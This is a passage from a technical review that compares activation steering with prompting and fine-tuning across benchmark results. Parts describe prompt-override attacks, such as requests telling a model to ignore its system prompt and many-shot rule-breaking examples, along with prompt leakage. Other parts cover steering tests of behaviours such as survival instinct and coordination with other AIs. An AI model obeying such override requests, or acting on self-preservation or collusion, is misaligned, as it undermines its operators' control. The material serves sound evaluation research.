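| Llama 2 13B Chat | CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% |
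| Gemma 7B | CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% |

All eight combinations failed the controllability gate. CAA passed the utility gate on every model, while ITI failed it on every model. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

These verdicts depend heavily on the thresholds. On Gemma 7B, CAA gained 0.16, which is enough, but ended below the required 0.70. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it ended at 0.77 but gained only 0.12, which is too little. A model that starts at 0.65 would have to reach 0.80 to pass, so a method can fail partly because the unsteered model already refuses often.

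The robustness gate is also hard to interpret. CAA passed on Gemma 7B with a probability of 0.48 on encoded questions but failed on Llama 2 7B Chat with 0.51. Gemma passed because its steered probability on normal questions was lower, so the drop on encoded questions was smaller. All eight values for encoded questions are close to 0.5, as they would be if the models were guessing between two answers. These older models may have been unable to read the encoding. Testing the unsteered models on the same encoded questions would show whether the steering had failed.

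Milder changes had mixed effects. The added role description raised CAA's target probability from 0.75 to 0.86 on Llama 2 13B Chat but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, PCA lowered accuracy on RACE, a reading comprehension test used to measure utility, by an average of 20 points across eight target behaviours. On the same average, ITI lowered it by 10 points and CAA changed it by less than 1 point. A curve plotting accuracy against steering effect would show whether slightly weaker PCA steering loses much less accuracy.

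### Variation from one input to the next

Steering can work on one prompt and fail on another of the same type. Yang and colleagues cite *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) as early evidence that steering is sensitive to individual examples and prompt conditions. In later multiple-choice experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of questions.

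Ding and colleagues report that on Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA raised the probability of the refusing answer by 0.12 on average, with a variance of 0.05 (a standard deviation of about 0.22). If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, steering would have lowered the probability on about 30% of questions. A method could pass the controllability gate with an average gain of 0.15 and a variance of 0.02, which on the same assumption would mean moving about one question in seven the wrong way.

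Each point on a trade-off curve is an average, so the curve doesn't show how often steering backfires on individual inputs. Reporting the share of inputs on which it backfires would show this.

### Agents after the first turn

Most of these tests score a single reply, but an agent (a model that acts over several steps with software tools) can start well and still fail the task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested steering on agents, reasoning, instruction following and safety judgements. It used Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, and the older Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

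In the single-turn tool test, the model should call a tool if it has everything it needs, ask for missing information, or decline if no tool fits. In the last two cases, a scripted second message supplies the missing information or tool, and the model should then make the call. A follow-up counts as a success only if both the first decision and the later call are correct. The table gives success rates in percent.

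| Method | Qwen3 8B, first decision | Qwen3 8B, follow-up | Llama 3.1 8B, first decision | Llama 3.1 8B, follow-up | Gemma 2 9B, first decision | Gemma 2 9B, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.0 | 13.0 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 38.7 | 20.5 |
| Prompting | 40.5 | 24.5 | 41.0 | 20.8 | 65.7 | 45.3 |
| CAA | 41.3 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 |
| PCA | 42.0 | 16.3 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 44.2 | 25.8 |
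| LAT | 40.3 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 26.5 |
| Linear probe | 41.0 | 17.5 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 39.5 | 21.3 |
| SAE | – | – | – | – | 46.3 | 24.0 |
| ITI | 32.8 | 14.3 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 44.8 | 21.3 |

On Qwen3 8B, PCA scored highest on first decisions but had a much lower follow-up rate than prompting. Cai and colleagues use this result to argue that first-turn tests can miss important failures. However, PCA's 1.5-point lead on first decisions could easily be chance, and it is much smaller than prompting's 8-point lead on follow-up. The two scores also cover different cases, because there is no follow-up when the model should call a tool immediately. PCA may have done well mainly on those cases. On the other two models, prompting led clearly on both scores.

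A harder test used 600 conversations in which the agent ran tools and later steps depended on earlier ones. The best steering method slightly beat prompting on every model, completing 63 conversations against 57 on Qwen3 8B, 42 against 28 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 against 6 on Gemma 2 9B. With success rates this low, neither approach controlled the agents reliably.

Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning without lowering accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe shortened it by 23%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 51% to 34%. Prompting the same model did better on both measures, shortening its reasoning by 30% and lowering accuracy only to 47%.

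## Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

In SteerScope, no steering method dominated the main prompting baseline, and in RealControlBench, prompting had the highest follow-up success rate on all three models. Some early steering work had reported the opposite. The dispute began with CAA, and much of it is about how much effort researchers put into the alternatives to steering.

### The dispute over CAA

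Panickssery and colleagues announced CAA in a 2023 online post. In it, Turner, a co-author, claimed that adding a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 Chat beat both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning at making answers more or less sycophantic, and that the three methods worked well together.

The few-shot prompts contained example answers that were sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neutral. On the 7B model, the sycophantic examples had almost no effect on sycophancy, while the CAA vector had a large one. The 13B results were less favourable to CAA. One commenter read the chart as showing that the sycophantic examples raised sycophancy more than the vector did, and that even the non-sycophantic examples seemed to raise it.

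Commenters objected that the examples didn't make clear what the model should imitate. An answer without flattery looks like any other answer, so a few in a row don't suggest that the model should avoid flattery. One commenter proposed simply asking the model not to be sycophantic. An author called the criticism fair, explaining that the team had written the prompts only to display the behaviour and hadn't optimised them. The author wanted to rerun the test with better prompts. The author also regretted instructing the model to be "helpful, honest and concise" in every condition, since asking for honesty may affect sycophancy.

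For the fine-tuning comparison, the team trained one layer of the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions they used for the vector. They then used Claude 2 to assess how often the model's written answers were sycophantic.

| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned toward sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

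The vector raised sycophancy by 14 points, fine-tuning raised it by 4.5, and using both raised it the most. For reducing sycophancy, the more useful goal, both methods came close to zero, so the test couldn't show which was better or whether they worked better together.

The fine-tuned models chose the intended letter on over 95% of new multiple-choice questions, so the training had worked. The table measures how well each method transfers from choosing letters to writing answers. An operator who wants less sycophantic text could instead fine-tune on examples of it, and a commenter asked why the comparison left this out.

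Turner argued that CAA can extract information that fine-tuning misses. Once training has pushed the probability of the sycophantic letter close to 1, the loss is close to zero, and further training on the same examples barely changes the model. CAA compares the activations under both letters, which still differ. Commenters suggested that a better loss, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), might capture much of this advantage. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it also uses both answers.

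### Stronger baselines in the published paper

In the published paper, Panickssery and colleagues replaced the few-shot examples with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which had worked better in early tests. The next table gives the average probability of the target answer on Llama 2 13B Chat, with CAA at strength 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | CAA | Both |
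|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Short-term reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

CAA and the system prompt worked about equally well on average, and combining them worked best on five of the seven behaviours. CAA beat the prompt by the most on hallucination, but the prompt had almost no effect there, which suggests that a different prompt is worth trying.

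The paper also extended the fine-tuning comparison to all seven behaviours, using the 7B model. GPT-4 rated the written answers, giving higher scores to answers that showed more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Fine-tuning | CAA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.94 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 6.49 | 4.70 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.84 | 5.80 |
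| Short-term reward | 1.65 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 8.86 | 5.66 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.62 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning beat CAA on five of the seven behaviours, although the training covered only answer letters. Sycophancy, the example in the announcement, was one of the two exceptions. Panickssery and colleagues did not fully optimize either method. They fine-tuned for one pass through the data at a single learning rate, and CAA might have scored higher at a strength above 1.

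They argue that the difficulty of finding a good prompt is a point in CAA's favour, because CAA needs no manual prompt writing. But CAA also needed a search, over every layer and then over several steering strengths. A fair comparison would include a similar search over prompts.

### How steering lost its lead on Gemini

Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind tested whether steering would help Gemini 1.5, a family of large models from 2024. CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to 1.5, so they trained vectors with BiPO instead. Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They used the same 256 training questions to train the vector, to train a LoRA, and as worked examples in a long prompt. They repeated the tests after Google updated the models.

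| | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and vector | 93.3% | no gain over LoRA |
| Vector trained on one question | gain of over 10 points | no significant gain |
| Written answers, compared side by side | steered model won 56.6% | slightly worse with steering |
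| Preference of an internal client | steering | system prompt |

The vector was about as accurate on both versions. Steering lost its lead because the second version learned far more from examples in the prompt, which raised the prompting baseline's score by 16 points. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version was unusually poor at learning from examples, and that noticing this earlier might have saved them a lot of time.

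The vector finished about 2 points behind prompting on a validation set of 256 questions. With separate samples, the standard error of such a difference would also be about 2 points, so the gap could be noise. The evidence that steering lost its 12-point lead is much stronger than the evidence that it became worse than prompting.

Several other early successes also disappeared. On the first version, some vectors raised TruthfulQA accuracy by about 11 points while preserving general abilities, and one of them also reduced one kind of sycophancy by 5 points. On the second version, such vectors transferred somewhat worse to other datasets than a prompt with 32 examples. LoRA needed little data too, gaining 13 points from 16 questions. An apparent rise from 25% to 56% on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers, came from a labelling error that reversed the correct answers.

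Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt TruthfulQA, because the vector might have led the models to exploit simple patterns in the questions. That would weaken the evidence that any of the three methods makes a model more truthful. Turner acknowledged that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher sceptical of steering's advantages, had predicted the outcome better.

Results on Gemma don't clearly show that steering falls further behind prompting as models improve. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared their RePS-trained edits with prompts written by a language model. The table gives AxBench scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

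| Model and layer | Prompt | RePS vector | RePS LoRA | RePS LoReFT | Vector's score as a share of the prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 | 108% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 | 83% |
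| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 | 82% |

The steering vector trailed prompting by roughly twice as much in absolute terms on the 27B model as on the 2B model at layer 20, but its score relative to prompting's hardly changed. The choice of layer made more difference than model size. LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on the 2B model but scored well below it on the larger models.

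### Kinds of prompt and how much tuning they need

"Prompting" can refer to very different baselines.

| Prompt | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | A template with the behaviour's name filled in | May be too vague to work |
| Model-written instruction | A fuller instruction from a language model, sometimes with examples | Depends on the model that writes it |
| Few-shot | A handful of worked examples | May not show what to imitate |
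| Many-shot | Dozens or hundreds of worked examples | Long, and some models learn little from it |
| Paired examples | A good and a bad answer to each question | The model may not understand the format |

Whether a method beats prompting can depend on whether the prompt is a fixed instruction or a model-written one. In SteerScope's English test on Gemma 2 2B, LoRA, RePS and FLAS all scored between the two prompts. On the 9B model, the two prompts' scores were only 0.043 apart.

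A few-shot prompt with paired examples would contain the same information that a contrastive method uses. Each example would be a question with one answer labelled good and another labelled bad, and the prompt would end with the new question and the label for a good answer. A commenter on the CAA work suggested this format but warned that models might need training to respond to it. Multiple-choice examples already provide some of this information because they include the wrong options alongside the correct one. For free-form behaviours, ordinary few-shot prompts leave out the negative examples.

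Instructions with the same meaning can affect a model differently, so a single wording is only one sample of what prompting can do. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely A-PSR, which trains an edit to imitate a prompt, reproduced the prompt's effect on Llama 3.2 3B. For sycophancy, from layer 10 onwards, A-PSR matched the original prompt's activations more closely than equivalent instructions did.

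The amount of tuning should depend on what the baseline is for.

- A fixed instruction needs no tuning if it represents what a casual user would type. A method that beats only this prompt has passed a weak test.
- A model-written instruction should get as many validation runs as the steering method. If the experimenter tries 15 combinations of layer and strength, 15 candidate prompts should compete on the same validation questions and the same score. The candidates should include different positions and degrees of emphasis.
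- Few-shot prompts need several draws of examples, for the same reason that steering vectors do. At least one version should also name the behaviour, which removes the ambiguity that commenters saw in the CAA prompts.
- A many-shot prompt should contain all the examples that the steering method receives, if they fit. COLD-Steer's few-shot baseline on Llama 2 had 10 of the 50 examples because the rest did not.

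Varying how strongly a prompt asks for a concept can also produce a trade-off curve for prompting. For example, one prompt might ask the model to mention the concept where it fits, and another to mention it in every sentence. This adjustment is coarser than changing a steering strength, but it shows more of the trade-off than a single prompt does.

### Are prompts easier to override?

An operator can write a prompt without access to the model's activations and revise it in minutes. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) therefore recommends always starting with a simple prompting baseline. In AxBench, which also has Wu as lead author, prompting had the highest average steering score. If a paragraph of instructions works better than a vector, someone who can use either has little reason to choose the vector.

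One reply is that a user can get a model to ignore a prompt but can't remove a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep concepts out of a model's answers. In the ordinary test, a language model rewrote requests to elicit the concept. The prompting baseline was an instruction to avoid the concept, while the steering methods applied their vectors with negative strengths. The score combines the concept's absence with the answer's relevance and fluency.

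The attack test used 20 rules that a program can check, and requests that explicitly told the model to ignore its system prompt. The two tests used different concepts, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | Ordinary, Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary, Gemma 3 27B | Attack, Gemma 3 12B | Attack, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the request | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
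| Prompt after the request | – | – | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, language-modelling loss | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.035 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting was clearly better than RePS on ordinary requests, but RePS was at least twice as good under attack. Wu, Yu and colleagues found the attack more effective on larger models, which they attribute to those models following instructions better. This ability leads a model to obey the operator's prompt, but also a user's request to ignore it.

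But this attack only targets prompts. It tells the model to ignore its system prompt, but doesn't tell it to counteract a steering vector. A fairer test would also let an attacker search for requests that work against the steered model. Steered models can be vulnerable too, since every method Goyal and Daumé tested made Llama 3.1 8B less safe on adversarial prompts. The prompting defence was also just text before or after the request, so the result may not apply to models trained to prioritise system messages over user messages.

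The second attack filled the context with question-and-answer pairs that broke the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, RePS did much better than a prompt placed before these examples, but only about as well as one placed after them. The prompt's position had a large effect in both attacks, but in opposite directions. Placing the prompt last also tended to make the model reveal it.

### Adjustable strength and difficult instructions

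Steering also lets an operator adjust the strength of the effect. Heyman and Vandeputte used this to compare methods at the same level of coherence as prompted answers. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
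| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |

A-PSR performed about as well as prompting on the Llama models and clearly better on Qwen. Difference-in-means performed far worse than prompting on all three models. Whether steering appears competitive with prompting therefore depends on which steering method is tested.

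A-PSR had an advantage over the prompt because it was trained on up to 1,000 prompted answers per trait, after judges had removed the unsuccessful ones. An experimenter could use the same judges to find the most effective instruction, or to pick the best of several prompted answers. Prompting might then catch up with A-PSR on Qwen.

A-PSR also beat the published prompting scores on AxBench for both Gemma 2 models, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, and the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. The AxBench scores don't measure most of the side effects that kept A-PSR from dominating prompting in SteerScope.

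Steering can work better than prompting when an instruction goes against the model's habits. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared the two methods on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the final answer in plain text. Models often box mathematical answers without being asked, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome a habit. A benchmark made up mostly of instructions that models follow easily will therefore favour prompting.

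Zhu and Zhu also suggest that experimenters often apply steering in a way that does unnecessary damage. Most steering methods edit every generated token, while a prompt acts only through the text at the start. In their experiments, adding the vector at just the last prompt token, or at five tokens starting there, often kept much of the control and preserved more accuracy on knowledge and mathematics tests.

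Their explanation comes from attention. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value from token j and aⱼ is its weight. Suppose the request has one token with weight 2 and value 0, and a last token with weight 1 and value 3. The output is (0 + 3)/3 = 1. Appending a prompt token with weight 1 and value 9 changes the output to (0 + 3 + 9)/4 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by changing the last token's weight to 2 and its value to 6, since (0 + 12)/4 is also 3.

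Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists under certain conditions if all other activations stay fixed. The edit matches the prompt's effect exactly only for some later tokens, because others may weight the prompt differently, and the match is harder to maintain for longer prompts. The proof covers one attention head, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a prompt throughout a model, but it does give a reason to include brief steering in comparisons with prompting.

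### Using both, or ruling out the prompt

Operators can use prompting and steering together. Heyman and Vandeputte did so for output-format instructions, such as writing a certain number of sections. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of instructions followed, then coherence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Prompting | S-PSR | A-PSR | Prompting and S-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 / 84.6 | 62.8 / 89.1 | 69.0 / 85.4 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
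| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 / 88.6 | 54.9 / 89.5 | 68.7 / 90.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 / 81.5 | 62.7 / 87.6 | 61.1 / 84.1 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 / 94.8 | 66.1 / 95.5 | 71.9 / 82.3 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

Adding steering to prompting raised instruction-following by 7 to 24 points over prompting alone and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. This is some of the best evidence that steering can be useful even where prompting is strong. But the extra effort went only into steering. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, or asking the model to check its answer, might produce part of the same gain.

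Steering alone was at a disadvantage on five of the 12 instruction types, because these take an argument, such as the number of sections, and one trained edit per type can't represent different numbers. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these five types out, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

Steering can be useful for some purposes even when prompting scores higher. Panickssery and colleagues propose using it to look for dangerous behaviours that survive safety training. A prompt that asks for the behaviour also tests whether the model will comply with the request, whereas steering can make the behaviour more likely without mentioning it. An operator may also want to guide the model without an instruction that users could extract from the conversation. The prompting score is still informative in these cases.

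### Matching fine-tuning by data, parameters or compute

Fine-tuning and steering can learn from the same labelled examples, so the most direct comparison gives them the same data. Results conflict. On Gemini, LoRA matched or beat the steering vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) introduced SKOP, a steering method that edits the queries attention heads use to look up earlier tokens. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP beat LoRA with every number of examples tested, and LoRA lost more general ability as the number of examples grew.

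That decline may have occurred because more data usually means more training updates, which move the weights further from their original values. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented it. *Don't Lose Focus* presents the test as a reference point, not an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning. Even with equal data, a comparison is fair only if the experimenter also tunes the fine-tuning settings.

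Matching the number of trained parameters instead tests how much each method can do with a small edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, ReFT and its own method on six reasoning and comprehension tasks. Its method adds a small trained network to the residual stream after every layer. The table gives each method's average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

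| Method | Share of parameters trained | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.41–0.45% | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, all layers | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| The paper's method | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One vector per layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

LoRA had about ten times as many parameters in this comparison because it did much worse with fewer. That is reasonable for a practical comparison, but it doesn't show which method makes better use of the same number of parameters. ReFT and the paper's method have equal parameter budgets but differ by 4 to 10 points, so parameter count is a poor predictor of how well an edit will work.

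The ranking also depends on the model and the tasks. The paper's method beat LoRA on both 1B models, while LoRA led on Qwen3 4B. On Gemma, LoRA's deficit came from ListOps, a test of evaluating long nested expressions, where it lost 12.2 points. On the other five tasks, it averaged slightly better than full fine-tuning. These tests all measure accuracy, so they don't show which method is better at changing a model's tone or values, or which has fewer side effects.

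Training more parameters didn't always help. In the same paper's instruction-following test on Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 10.5% at rank 8 and 9.6% at rank 16. The win rate was 11.5% for full fine-tuning and 11.3% for the paper's method. The standard errors were about 0.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment on models that generate images and video. It compares steering vectors with a LoRA that has the same parameter count, training samples and number of updates. Both were trained to reproduce the improvement each model had gained from reinforcement learning. There was no clear difference between them on three models, but on a fourth, the vectors recovered 112% of the improvement and the LoRA 70%. LoRA was better at reproducing fine-tuning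 that had taught a model to draw particular people or objects.

Vectors may therefore be enough to strengthen something a model can already do, while new content needs edits that vary with the input. The same may not hold for language models, but the design would transfer easily to a test on them.

A LoRA can also learn something close to a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded how a trained LoRA changed the activations of 20 tokens in a prompt, extracted one common direction and added it to the original model. In early layers, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA on the test task but were less consistent and generalised worse. So when a LoRA beats difference-in-means, the advantage may come mostly from training on answers, as it did on Xu and colleagues' personality test.

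Steering methods and fine-tuning baselines should also be trained on the same signal. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their best AxBench edits to imitate a prompt's effect on activations, but took their LoRA scores from earlier papers in which LoRA was trained on text. Training a LoRA with the same imitation loss would show whether PSR's advantage comes from the form of its edit.

Compute is the third resource to match. Panickssery and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two GPUs (20 GPU-minutes), while building a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one. But these times leave out the search over layers and strengths, which can take far longer than building the vector.

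A comparison should match methods on whichever resource is scarce. Someone with 50 labelled answers should match data and let each method use whatever training it needs. A company that stores a separate edit for each of 10,000 customers may care more about parameters. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, 10,000 LoRAs that are each 0.45% of the model's size take about 110 GB, while 10,000 edits at 0.04% take about 10 GB. For a single edit, the difference is about 10 MB and hardly matters.

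### What each method costs to run

Steering papers often say that steering takes less computation than prompting. *On representation steering* questions this and estimates the computation involved, but its figures are inconsistent. For a 50-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the text gives 0.0001% extra computation, the table gives 0.008%, and the formula gives about 0.014%. The formula also counts only one attention head per layer and omits the feed-forward parts of the network, which account for most of the computation.

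The following estimate assumes a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and for every token each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. When processing a later token, the model uses the keys to compute how much weight to give each earlier token.

1. Each token in the context takes up 2 × 32 × 128 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.52 MB of memory. A context of 4,096 tokens takes up 2.1 GB.
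2. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion. Each token already in the context adds about 0.52 million, so with 4,096 tokens the total is about 16.1 billion.
3. A steering prompt adds its own tokens to the context. A vector adds 4,096 numbers to memory and 4,096 additions per token.

| Addition to a 4,096-token context | Extra memory | Share of context memory | Extra operations per generated token | Share of total |
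|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | 8 KB | 0.0004% | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| LoRA of rank 8 on one matrix | 131 KB | 0.006% | 131,000 | 0.0008% |
| 100-token prompt | 52 MB | 2.4% | 52 million | 0.3% |
| 400-token prompt | 210 MB | 9.8% | 210 million | 1.3% |
| 256 examples of 50 tokens each | 6.7 GB | 313% | 6.7 billion | 42% |

Merging a LoRA into the weights removes its extra computation, but this is impractical when different users need different LoRAs at the same time. A prompt adds computation because the model has to process it once before answering. Processing 100 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion operations, though the program can store the result and reuse it if every request begins with the same prompt.

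For a short instruction, Wu's conclusion still holds after the arithmetic is corrected. A 100-token prompt adds far more computation than a vector, but the 0.3% it adds is too little to decide between them. With many-shot prompting, however, the 256 examples that put prompting ahead of steering on Gemini would, at 50 tokens each, quadruple this model's context memory and add about 42% to the computation for each generated token. A vector trained on the same examples would add almost nothing, so an operator might reasonably choose it despite slightly lower accuracy.
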